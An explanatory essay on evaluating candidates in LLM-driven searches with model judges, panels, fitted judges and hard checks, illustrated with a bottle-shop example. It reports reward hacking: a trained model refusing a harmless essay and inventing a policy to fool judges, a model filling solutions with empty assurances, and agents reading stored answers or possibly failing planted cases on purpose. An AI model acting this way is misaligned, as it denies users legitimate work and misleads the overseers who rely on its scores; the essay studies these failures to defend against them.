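About half of the eight leukemia drugs worked, a respectable result that shows Co-Scientist can produce useful hypotheses. But it is little evidence that the ratings are reliable, because experts picked the drugs from a list of top-ranked candidates and nobody tested low-ranked ones for comparison. If half of those had worked too, the tournament would have added nothing. Another result does support the ranking a little. When asked how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, Co-Scientist ranked highest the explanation that a research group had already confirmed but not yet published.

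A direct test of the ratings would run the same experiment on a few of the top-rated hypotheses and a few chosen at random from the pool. Without such a test, it is sensible to use Elo ratings only to decide what to test next, as Huo and colleagues do. Their system selects the four highest-rated hypotheses in each round and records what each one predicts before checking it against patient data. It also reports cases where the data point in the opposite direction.

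### Research ideas before and after the work

Two Stanford studies measured what happens to the ratings of research ideas after someone carries out the ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them blind. The reviewers found the AI ideas more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a language model ranked them in a tournament. The model agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time; guessing would give 50%. The reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, so the model had no firm human consensus to match.

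In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from the earlier study. The AI system, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. Each participant ran the experiments, which took an average of 103 hours, and wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of ten.

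| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas started with a significant lead over the human ideas on all four measures and ended slightly behind. When each idea counts once, that final deficit could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further. The winner's curse doesn't explain the fall, because nobody used the reviewers' first scores to pick the ideas for the follow-up.

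Changes to the projects explain only a little of the gap. Participants could alter experimental details, such as a dataset or a sample size, but not the proposed method. Six AI ideas originally included studies with human raters, which participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left out those six.

The larger difference was in what the reviewers could see. In many of the first reviews, the reviewer assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers took them into account in almost every review. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that had not been apparent from the proposals.

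The most worrying result for a search is that the first scores predicted the later ones poorly. The correlation between the first and later overall scores was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement, it was −0.32 among the AI ideas. With so few projects, all these figures are compatible with zero, but none is close to a useful correlation. In this sample, choosing the AI ideas that experts liked best on paper would have been no better than choosing at random.

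Those experts were independent of the search and knew the field, so even a well-qualified human panel can miss the same flaws as an AI judge if both see only the proposal. The study covered only new ways of prompting language models, and its AI ideas came from a model that is now old, so newer systems may propose ideas that hold up better. When ideas take few resources to test, a search can avoid the problem by scoring results directly. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) does this in an evolutionary search that keeps ideas whose experiments beat a baseline.

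### Whether a second judge is enough

Experiments and expert panels are slow, so many developers prefer to check a winner with a second language model. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this kind of check in model training (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). A model writes answers, a judge scores them from 0 to 9, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, much as selection does in a search.

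The researchers used scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller judges based on Qwen3 on those scores, then used these judges to supervise the training of other models. They did not use the large judge in that last stage. Afterwards, it scored the finished models' answers to 1,000 new requests, so the check used both new requests and a different evaluator.

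Some of the small judges scored answers immediately, and others reasoned first. The table shows each judge's agreement with the large judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and the scores that trained models eventually received.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Its own scores | Large judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | High | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | High | Low |
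| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 85.1 | High | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the large judge's reasoning too | 85.9 | High | High |

In the first three rows, low scores from the large second judge revealed that the models had learned to exploit the judge that trained them. Detailed rubrics written by the large judge didn't prevent this. Agreement on ordinary answers was also a poor predictor of which judge would resist exploitation, since the judge with the highest agreement was among those exploited.

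The apparent success in the last row came from answers that tricked the judge. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the model's answers and found the same strategy in all of them. The large judge scored them highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The study had no human ratings, but an answer that refuses to write a harmless essay has plainly failed.

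The trick also worked on a third judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in pairs on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The benchmark used different requests and a different scoring method. On its creative-writing part, the same model beat the reference system 89.6% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3. On the other part, which consists of hard practical prompts, the trick worked less well, and the model won only 39.1% of the time. Models trained from two other starting points did not score as high on the benchmark.

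The small judge was trained to imitate the large judge's reasoning, so it probably has some of the same weaknesses. A model that fooled the small judge could then fool the large one too, even though the large judge never scored it during training. The small judge was not trained to imitate GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the large judge. The study did not test these answers with a judge from a third company.

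An evolutionary search applies less optimization pressure than this training did. The strategy emerged only after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps, with many answers scored at each step, while a typical search tries a few hundred candidates. A proposer that writes bottle descriptions is also unlikely to come up with a fake policy. But a search can exploit subtler shared errors, such as a bias toward long or polished text, without discovering a special strategy.

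A second judge's approval is weaker evidence of a real improvement the more often the exploits that fool the search's judge also fool the second. Suppose 30% of winning candidates lead because they exploit the search's judge, and the second judge approves 90% of the genuine improvements.

| Chance that an exploit also fools the second judge | Exploits among approved winners | Exploits among rejected winners |
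|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 79% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

The second judge's approval reduces the risk from 30% to 5% if the two judges make largely different errors, but barely reduces it if they share nearly all their errors. A developer can estimate how often the second judge repeats the first one's errors by giving it candidates that the first is known to overrate, such as a description promising three days of hot tea. This test covers only known errors.

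People can find others by reading the winners. The fake refusals would have been obvious to anyone who opened a few answers, but a modest loss of quality is harder to detect. If shoppers prefer the winning description to the first draft 60% of the time, the shop needs about 200 blind comparisons for an 80% chance of confirming the preference, and nearly 800 if they prefer it 55% of the time.

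## What a panel of different judges adds

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the invented policy that fooled the second judge also fooled a third. A panel is harder to fool than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges score a long bottle description whose true quality is 6. Each judge overrates long texts by half a point and also makes an error of its own.

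| Judge | True quality | Shared error | Own error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | +0.5 | +0.9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 6.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 6.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 6.2 |
| Average | 6.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 6.5 |

Averaging cancels the judges' own errors, but the panel still overrates the text by half a point. If the shared error has variance *C* and each judge's own error has variance *U*, the average of *k* judges has an error variance of *C* + *U*/*k*, so adding judges shrinks only the second term. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a panel with a shared bias grows, a model trained on the panel's scores converges on whatever the biased average rewards.

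The judges' scores can't reveal the shared error, because the table would show the same scores if the text deserved a 6.5 and the judges had no error in common. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these two cases, because disagreement between judges reflects only the errors they don't share.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic graded other models' diagnoses. Their scores were so close that using the median instead of the mean made no clear difference, but the three models were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers could detect this gap only because they had 300 expert scores for comparison.

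### Nine judges, about two votes

Effective votes are the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* judges of similar quality whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

Every judge counts fully when the correlation between judges is 0, and the whole panel counts as one judge when it is 1. As the panel grows, its effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so a panel of any size counts as no more than two votes when ρ is 0.5.

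Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

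9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 pairs, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items. The last column shows a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but errs independently of the others.

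| Task | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Text pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched the panel on the first set and beat it on the others. Kohli picked the best judge using the same answers, which inflates its accuracy somewhat, but with 1,000 items that can't explain a lead of 6.5 points. A panel of equally good judges with 2.18 effective votes has a little under half the error variance of one member. A single judge with error variance that low can therefore do as well as the panel.

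The best single judge varied between datasets. Qwen3 32B led on the first set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the chatbot answers. A panel is therefore the safer choice for a developer who has no labelled examples of the task with which to identify the best judge. On the first set, the panel's majority vote beat its average member by about 4.5 points.

Some of the shared errors may be disputes about the right answer. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the set on which people disagreed most. Afrin and Shihab show that an error in the reference makes every judge look wrong in the same direction. For example, if random error in the reference had half the variance of a judge's error, a true correlation of 0.391 between judges' errors would appear as 0.59, and nine judges would seem to be worth 1.6 votes instead of 2.2. But Kohli's panel was worth 2.67 votes even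 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so doubtful labels explain only a small part of the problem.

### Twenty-one judges on product listings

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, got a better result from a panel on a task close to the shop's. Their 21 judges were seven models from different developers, each run with three prompts. The judges read 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages and checked one claim about each product. For a laptop stand described as having a silver finish, "color: silver" is correct, "color: black" is incorrect, and "weight: 1.2 kg" is unknown.

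The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 when two judges used the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 when they used different models. The average across all pairs was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, their majority vote was right for 95.2% of listings, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

The way the researchers made the answer key favours the panel. The program that wrote the listings also supplied a label for each claim. The researchers accepted the label without review if most judges agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of listings, and an expert decided the rest. When an expert later checked 400 of the accepted labels, 12 were wrong, all on listings that had divided the judges. Weighting this result by the share of divided listings suggests that the panel got credit for wrong answers on about 2% of the whole set.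 Any judge that correctly dissented on those listings lost credit. The panel's three-point lead is therefore probably too large, but the audit isn't enough to show how much of it is real.

Panels of three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for panels of one model with three prompts. Nine judges from three models reached 93.7%. With three calls per candidate, it is therefore better to use three models than three prompts, since rewording the prompt leaves most of a model's errors in place.

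### Similar mistakes from different companies

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors differ. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.16. Two models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than two from different developers. When Kohli kept just the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

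Larger studies found the same pattern in 2025. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models from different companies also made similar mistakes. Some wrong options are tempting, so some of this overlap could occur without a shared origin.

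Accurate models agree often just by being right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

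where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Goel and colleagues warn that this could weaken panels, since a developer who picks the strongest judges also picks those most likely to fail together. Both studies cover models that are now old, and neither shows how similar today's strongest models are.

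A judge's similarity to the proposer also matters. In a study by Goel and colleagues, nine judges marked 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. A panel reduces the effect of one judge's self-preference, but it may still be too generous if the proposer resembles every judge.

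In Kohli's test, asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation between them to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Using judges trained on different material might help more than just using different models, much as CrossFit improved with separate documents but not with a separate model alone.

### Average, majority or minimum

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, an early study of language-model panels, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. A search that uses such a panel also needs a rule for combining the judges' scores into one decision, and the choice of rule can change which candidate wins.

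| Description | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6.3 | 3 |
| Plain | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | **6** |
| Promises three days of hot tea | 5 | 7 | 10 | **7.3** | 5 |

The false promise has the highest average because Judge 3 gives high scores to big numbers. A majority vote picks the vivid text, which two of the three judges score above each rival, and ignores how low Judge 3 scores it. The minimum picks the plain text, since a candidate needs a decent score from every judge. This rule is the hardest of the three to exploit through one judge's weakness, but a single mistaken low score can eliminate a good candidate. If one judge is stricter than the others about everything, its score is always the minimum and the other judges have no influence, so the shop would first have to put the judges on a common scale.

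In experiments, the choice of rule for combining scores has made little difference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined five reward models to choose among up to 64 outputs. Taking the mean score was usually best or close to it, and taking the minimum was worse overall. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement helped slightly with the smaller reward models on one summarization task.

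Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for picking an answer on 120 school mathematics problems. A very weak model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct for 44 of the problems. Using the mean of five models' scores gave a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the mean with a penalty for disagreement, and a weighting based on correlations each gave 13, and a more elaborate statistical method gave 11. The best single scorer, which the researchers had chosen on other problems, gave 9. Every rule therefore missed most of the 44 problems, and the differences between the rules could all be due to chance. Over all possible panels, however, five scorers picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

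Kohli also tried weighting the judges by their accuracy, which changed the result by at most 0.2 points. Weights based on correlations between the judges' errors raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on the chatbot answers but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on the likelier explanations. A plain average or majority vote is a reasonable default, since more complicated rules need labelled data and have not reliably done better.

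A developer who mainly wants to keep bad candidates out can require unanimous approval, a rule that *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies to database queries written by language models. If three independent judges each pass 10% of bad candidates, all three pass only one in a thousand. But if 5% of bad candidates have a flaw that none of the judges can detect, at least 5% get through. The rule also rejects more good candidates than a single judge would, because three independent judges that each wrongly reject 10% of them would together reject 27%.

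Rotating the judges, with a different one scoring each generation, takes one call per candidate instead of three. A text that wins because Judge 3 gives higher scores to texts with big numbers would lose that advantage in the next generation, provided the search re-scores the survivors, as it should after any change of judge. But each choice would depend on one judge's errors, without the noise reduction of an average, and a bias that all the judges share would still affect every generation. This is reasoning from how the loop works, and none of these studies tested it.

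### A panel inside the loop

Few studies seem to have tested panels within an evolutionary search. Most of the evidence comes from one-off evaluation, where nobody adapts the items to the panel. A search adapts its candidates to the panel's scores, so errors that the judges share can matter more.

The first is the number of candidates. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a panel's average error has variance *v* and no tendency to produce unusually large errors, then the score of the best of *K* candidates overstates its quality by at most

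√(2*v* ln *K*)

on average, apart from any error that is the same for every candidate. The table works this out for judges whose own errors have a standard deviation of one point.

| Panel | 32 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.9 | 1.2 |

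These are upper limits, so the actual overstatement may be much smaller. Nine judges as correlated as Kohli's lower the limit by about a third, while nine independent ones would lower it by two thirds. Adding more judges of the same kind beyond nine lowers it very little. Trying more candidates raises the limit again, and with nine correlated judges and 1,000 candidates it is nearly as high as with one judge and 32 candidates.

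The second is inheritance. Suppose five judges score each description, and promising three days of hot tea earns an extra point from one of them, while length earns an extra half point from all five. The promise raises the average by 0.2 and length raises it by 0.5. A real improvement worth 0.3 would beat the promise but lose to length. Averaging dilutes the exploit that only one judge rewards but not the one they all reward, so later generations would inherit length. As survivors collect more features that every judge overrates, effective votes measured on first drafts will probably overstate the protection the panel still gives. The limit in the table doesn't cover this case, since it holds for an adaptive search only if earlier results don't lead the search toward candidates that the panel overrates.

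Training experiments, which usually apply more optimization pressure than a search, support this argument. Eisenstein and colleagues built some panels from reward models that shared the same pretraining (initial training on general text) and others from models that were pretrained separately. They first used the panels to choose among summaries, and a larger reward model graded the results. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's ordinary output 85.3% of the time. That rose to 87.3% with five models that shared pretraining and 90% with five pretrained separately.

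The researchers then trained models against the more diverse panels, and the models learned to produce features that all five members overrated. A chatbot came to write roughly half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data, among preferred and rejected answers alike. Summaries doubled in length, but those from a model trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so there was less in them that could be wrong.

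Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran a similar test with prompted judges. A small Qwen model solved school mathematics problems, and its reward depended on the probability a judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model judged itself, its accuracy rose and later collapsed, while its reward kept rising. Its solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

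The researchers then averaged the model's own verdict with those of three fixed models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually fell again. The model had found empty forms of reasoning that most of the judges accepted. All four judges were small, and one was the model in training, so a stronger panel might have delayed the drop in accuracy.

Before relying on a panel in its search, a shop can test whether the judges share errors. It can run a short trial, have shoppers rate a few hundred of the evolved descriptions, and subtract those ratings from each judge's scores to get that judge's errors. Correlating these errors among descriptions of the same product shows which judges duplicate each other. Errors in the shoppers' ratings would look like errors that the judges share, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using two independent sets of ratings and calculating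 one judge's errors from the first set and the other judge's from the second. A mistake in either set then affects only one judge's errors.

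## Tying the judge to outside evidence

Sales are the bottle shop's one measure that doesn't depend on any judge's taste, but they are too slow for scoring every description in a search that tries hundreds. If 31 in a thousand visitors buy after reading one text and 29 in a thousand after another, the shop needs about 114,000 visitors per text for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A few real outcomes can still improve a search. The shop could fit its judge to past sales before the search, or test only the most promising descriptions during it. The shop also knows some facts about the bottle, and a simple program can use them to reject a false description, however highly the judge scores it.

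### A judge fitted to known rewards

The judge in JET is a program that combines a language-model prompt with ordinary code. Teng and colleagues fitted it to the known rewards on 500 clothing tasks over 20 rounds, then used another 300 tasks to choose the version to freeze.

In one example, an agent had to buy an ivory and blue rug measuring 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet for less than $130. It bought the right rug for $100 but in the wrong size, which earned a reward of 0.83 out of 1. A judge with a fixed, unfitted rubric gave the purchase 0.32 and wrongly marked the price as a problem. The fitted judge gave it 0.83 and identified the size as the only error.

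On 300 clothing tasks not used in the fitting, the fitted judge's average error was 0.117, compared with 0.158 for the fixed rubric. Without the call to the language model, the program's own rules alone had an error of 0.115. Much of the judge's improvement apparently came from ordinary code that compares a purchase with the request.

The frozen judge then guided 40 rounds of search on 500 garden, beauty, electronics and grocery tasks with hidden rewards. In each round, GPT-5.5 rewrote the shopping agent's program. The table shows results on 500 tasks that the search never used, averaged over five runs that all began with a basic program.

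| Who scored the candidates | Reward on unseen tasks | Perfect purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer itself | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Fixed-rubric judge | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| Fitted judge | 0.792 | 50.6% |

The result in the first row is better than it looks. On the tasks used for the search, the reward doubled without an outside judge, from 0.304 for the starting program to 0.614 for the programs the proposer chose. The proposer overrated its choices, giving them an average of 0.78, but they were only 0.012 below the best programs its searches had produced. This is good evidence that self-grading can be useful. It doesn't show how much the self-scores contributed, because the proposer also read records of what each program did and could fix visible mistakes. A search with random selection would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include one.

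### Where JET's advantage came from

Most of the fitted judge's lead came from better candidates rather than a better final choice among them. Choosing the best program from the fixed-rubric searches would have raised their reward on the search tasks only from 0.697 to 0.705, while the fitted judge's searches reached 0.780. The judge influenced the candidates throughout the search by choosing the parents and writing comments that the proposer used for its next rewrites.

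The size of the fitted judge's lead over the fixed-rubric judge is uncertain. In a second series of five runs with the same tasks and search settings, a fitted judge reached only 0.687 on unseen tasks. That is 0.10 below the main result and slightly below the fixed-rubric judge's 0.701. Fitting still improved the judge in the second series, where the same program scored 0.333 before fitting and 0.580 when the researchers fitted only its prompt. But this series had no fixed-rubric condition, so it couldn't confirm the comparison in the table.

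The fitted judge also scored failures too generously. It gave 15 shopping trips that earned nothing an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.15 from the fixed-rubric judge. Such failures were rare here, but a search might select one that the judge scored highly and generate more candidates like it.

To find out what a perfect judge would achieve, Teng and colleagues used PushT, in which a program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The true score is the share of the target that the block covers, and the fitted judge calculated it exactly from the block's visible position. Searches with this exact judge started from a program that covered none of the target and reached 0.768. The fixed-rubric judge reached 0.620, so its errors lowered the score by about 0.15. Self-selection did about as well as the fixed rubric, at 0.631. Even with the exact judge, almost a quarter of the target stayed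 uncovered, because the proposer had not written a better program.

Both experiments kept the same scoring rule throughout. A rug in the wrong size loses credit for the same reason as a shirt in the wrong size, so what the judge learned from clothing still applied. The judge would have to generalize further if the shop fitted it to bottle sales and used it for toys, because parents may care about things that bottle buyers don't consider.

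A judge can sometimes improve without known rewards. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede et al., 2026) evolved scoring programs for simulated robots that stack blocks or work in a kitchen. A majority vote of ten language-model judgments decided which scoring program to keep and freeze. Among the robot programs that the searches selected, the frozen program's scores correlated with actual success at 0.92 and 0.87 on the two tasks. Searches using it succeeded in 97% and 100% of trials, while searches using a scoring program written in one attempt never completed either task. There were only three runs of each kind. The block task leaves a clear record of where every object ended up, so success is easier to recognize there than in an essay.

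### Measuring a few candidates for real

Some tests are possible but slow. Repeatedly charging and discharging a battery to see how well it ages takes about four days, and simulating a large computer network can take 11 to 27 hours. Engineers often train a faster model on a few real results and use its predictions to guide the search. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Janus* how such a model can fail when it isn't updated during the search. They trained one to predict how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein glow, using variants close to the natural protein. As the search moved away from those variants, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

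Janus keeps updating its stand-ins and never lets their scores decide which candidate survives.

1. A language model writes several small programs that predict a candidate's real score, using what it knows about the physics or economics of the task. Janus adjusts the numbers in these programs to fit the measurements so far.
2. The model also writes new candidates. The predictors score them, and the candidates wait in a queue.
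3. At intervals, Janus measures one candidate for real. Some of these candidates skip the ranking, in case all the predictors share an error.
4. A measured candidate can join the population if it is valid. After each batch of measurements, Janus refits the predictors and re-scores the queue.

The ranking in step 3 uses

priority = *a* × *p* × *s* + *b* × *p* × *u* + *c* × *n*,

where *p* is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, *s* its predicted quality, *u* the uncertainty of that prediction and *n* how unusual the candidate is. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set the balance. A search that used only the first term would keep measuring what its predictors already favored and would seldom discover that they were wrong.

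Only measured candidates become parents, so an overrated candidate wastes one measurement and goes no further. The table compares how many measurements Janus and an ordinary search that measured every candidate each needed to reach 99% of the ordinary search's final gain.

| Task | Ordinary search | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Designing an optical device | 48 | 40 |
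| Running a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%, with three runs per method on each task. The "real" measurements were detailed simulations, so the method still needs testing in physical experiments. When it could not evolve new predictors, the final gain fell from 656% to 430% on the optical device and from 6.0% to 5.2% on network queues.

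Janus also did better than a judge that only read the evidence, a language model that saw up to 50 measured candidates in its prompt and predicted the score of each new one. Averaged over the budget, searches using this judge made less progress than Janus on all five tasks, and they used about eight times as many tokens per measurement. Putting last month's sales figures into the judge's prompt may therefore be a poor substitute for fitting a predictive model to them. However, the result may not apply to bottle descriptions, because batteries obey equations that a model can write down and nobody has such equations for bottle descriptions.

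### Freezing the judge or updating it

A frozen judge scores every candidate on the same scale, but it can become outdated. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) reports a case at Meta, where an agent writes changes to make code run faster. A judge predicted whether staff would merge or abandon each change. After the agent's workflow changed, the researchers refitted the judge's prompt to recent decisions. The table shows how well the judge agreed with staff on changes not used for fitting, corrected for chance so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

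| Judge | 17 current changes | 16 older changes |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Refitted | 0.51 | −0.02 |

These samples are very small, and the 95% interval for the improvement on current changes runs from 0.00 to 0.74. If the pattern is real, it complicates the advice to re-score surviving candidates after a change of judge. Re-scoring puts old and new candidates on one scale, but the new judge may be no more accurate than chance on the old ones.

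Real outcomes can also mislead the fitting. Among 57 abandoned changes for which reviewers had given a reason, only 27 had a problem visible in the code. The others were dropped for reasons such as being duplicates or out of date. Shahidi and colleagues had a second model read each change together with its outcome and discard cases where the code didn't explain the outcome. When they deliberately reversed about a quarter of the labels, this step reduced the share of wrong labels only from 24.9% to 20.4%. The shop would have a similar problem if sales rose because of a discount.

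Updating a judge during a search can also leave stored scores on different scales. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, measured the effect of mixed scales in a search with exact answers. The search scored the first ten candidates on 300 questions and later ones on 60 especially informative questions. Raw averages and scores converted to one fixed scale ranked the candidates about equally well overall, with correlations of 0.865 and 0.862. The top ten by raw average, however, fell short of the true top ten by 0.0102, compared with 0.0043 for the top ten by converted score. Both losses are small, but the overall correlations didn't reveal the difference between them.

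A search can keep its scores comparable between updates by changing the judge only at set points. In *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a checking program for each of 30 computer tasks, such as reorganizing folders. Each checker stayed fixed during a search, and a revised version had to repeat every earlier verdict on its test cases. According to the benchmark's own checkers, a weaker agent went from solving 6 tasks to 18, and a stronger one from 27 to 30. The model-written checkers also accepted three wrong results from the weaker agent. Revising the checkers fixed all three errors, but the researchers needed the benchmark's checkers to find them.

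*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule over a long search. At each checkpoint, a new judge can replace the current one only if it does better on a fixed set of human labels or objective results. If each judge's estimated accuracy on that set is off by at most η, the new judge can be at most 2η less accurate than the old one. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge and re-scores a candidate only when the search returns to it.

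The checkpoints grow further apart, which limits the amount of re-scoring. If each one comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, re-scoring everything at every checkpoint adds at most 2*B* evaluations to a search of *B*. On held-out programming tasks, agents from this search passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for agents from a search without the evolving judge. The judge had supplemented exact tests there, so the gain doesn't isolate the benefit of updating it. In a separate experiment on writing scientific papers, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the reviewers were AI agents.

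### Checks that overrule the judge

Outside evidence can stop a bad candidate without improving the judge. For example, a few lines of code could reject every bottle description with a figure above twelve hours, including the one that promises three days of hot tea.

Wahi built such checks into a system for improving agents' prompts, after failures like the empty rubric that won a search. The system also divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it. A critic diagnoses failed cases, an optimizer drafts an edit, and a "teacher" approves or rejects it. A separate coordinator runs the tests and applies approved edits.

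Before the teacher sees an edit, code checks that it adds at most one example, normally changes at most two instructions, and doesn't tell the agent to open files or run commands. The prompt must also keep its agreed output format. An edit that fails any of these checks can't be applied, even if the teacher approves it. After applying an edit, the coordinator reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate has fallen.

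Wahi also plants test cases that no honest candidate can pass. The idea came from an accident in which one contract case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had found the stored answers passed it, which exposed them. The shop could ask for a batch number that appears only in its answer file, so any candidate that supplies the number must have seen the file. These cases can't detect a candidate that merely flatters the judge, and an agent could evade detection by failing them on purpose.

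Over about fifty rounds on ten sets of tests, Wahi recorded 13 rejections.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Edit added too many examples | 2 |
| Edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. Running the tests was clearly more reliable than asking a model to read the edit. But the automatic checks probably prevented less than the total of 13 suggests. Both edits with too many examples came from an optimizer whose own instructions allowed three examples, and Wahi credits a person with finding the placeholder.

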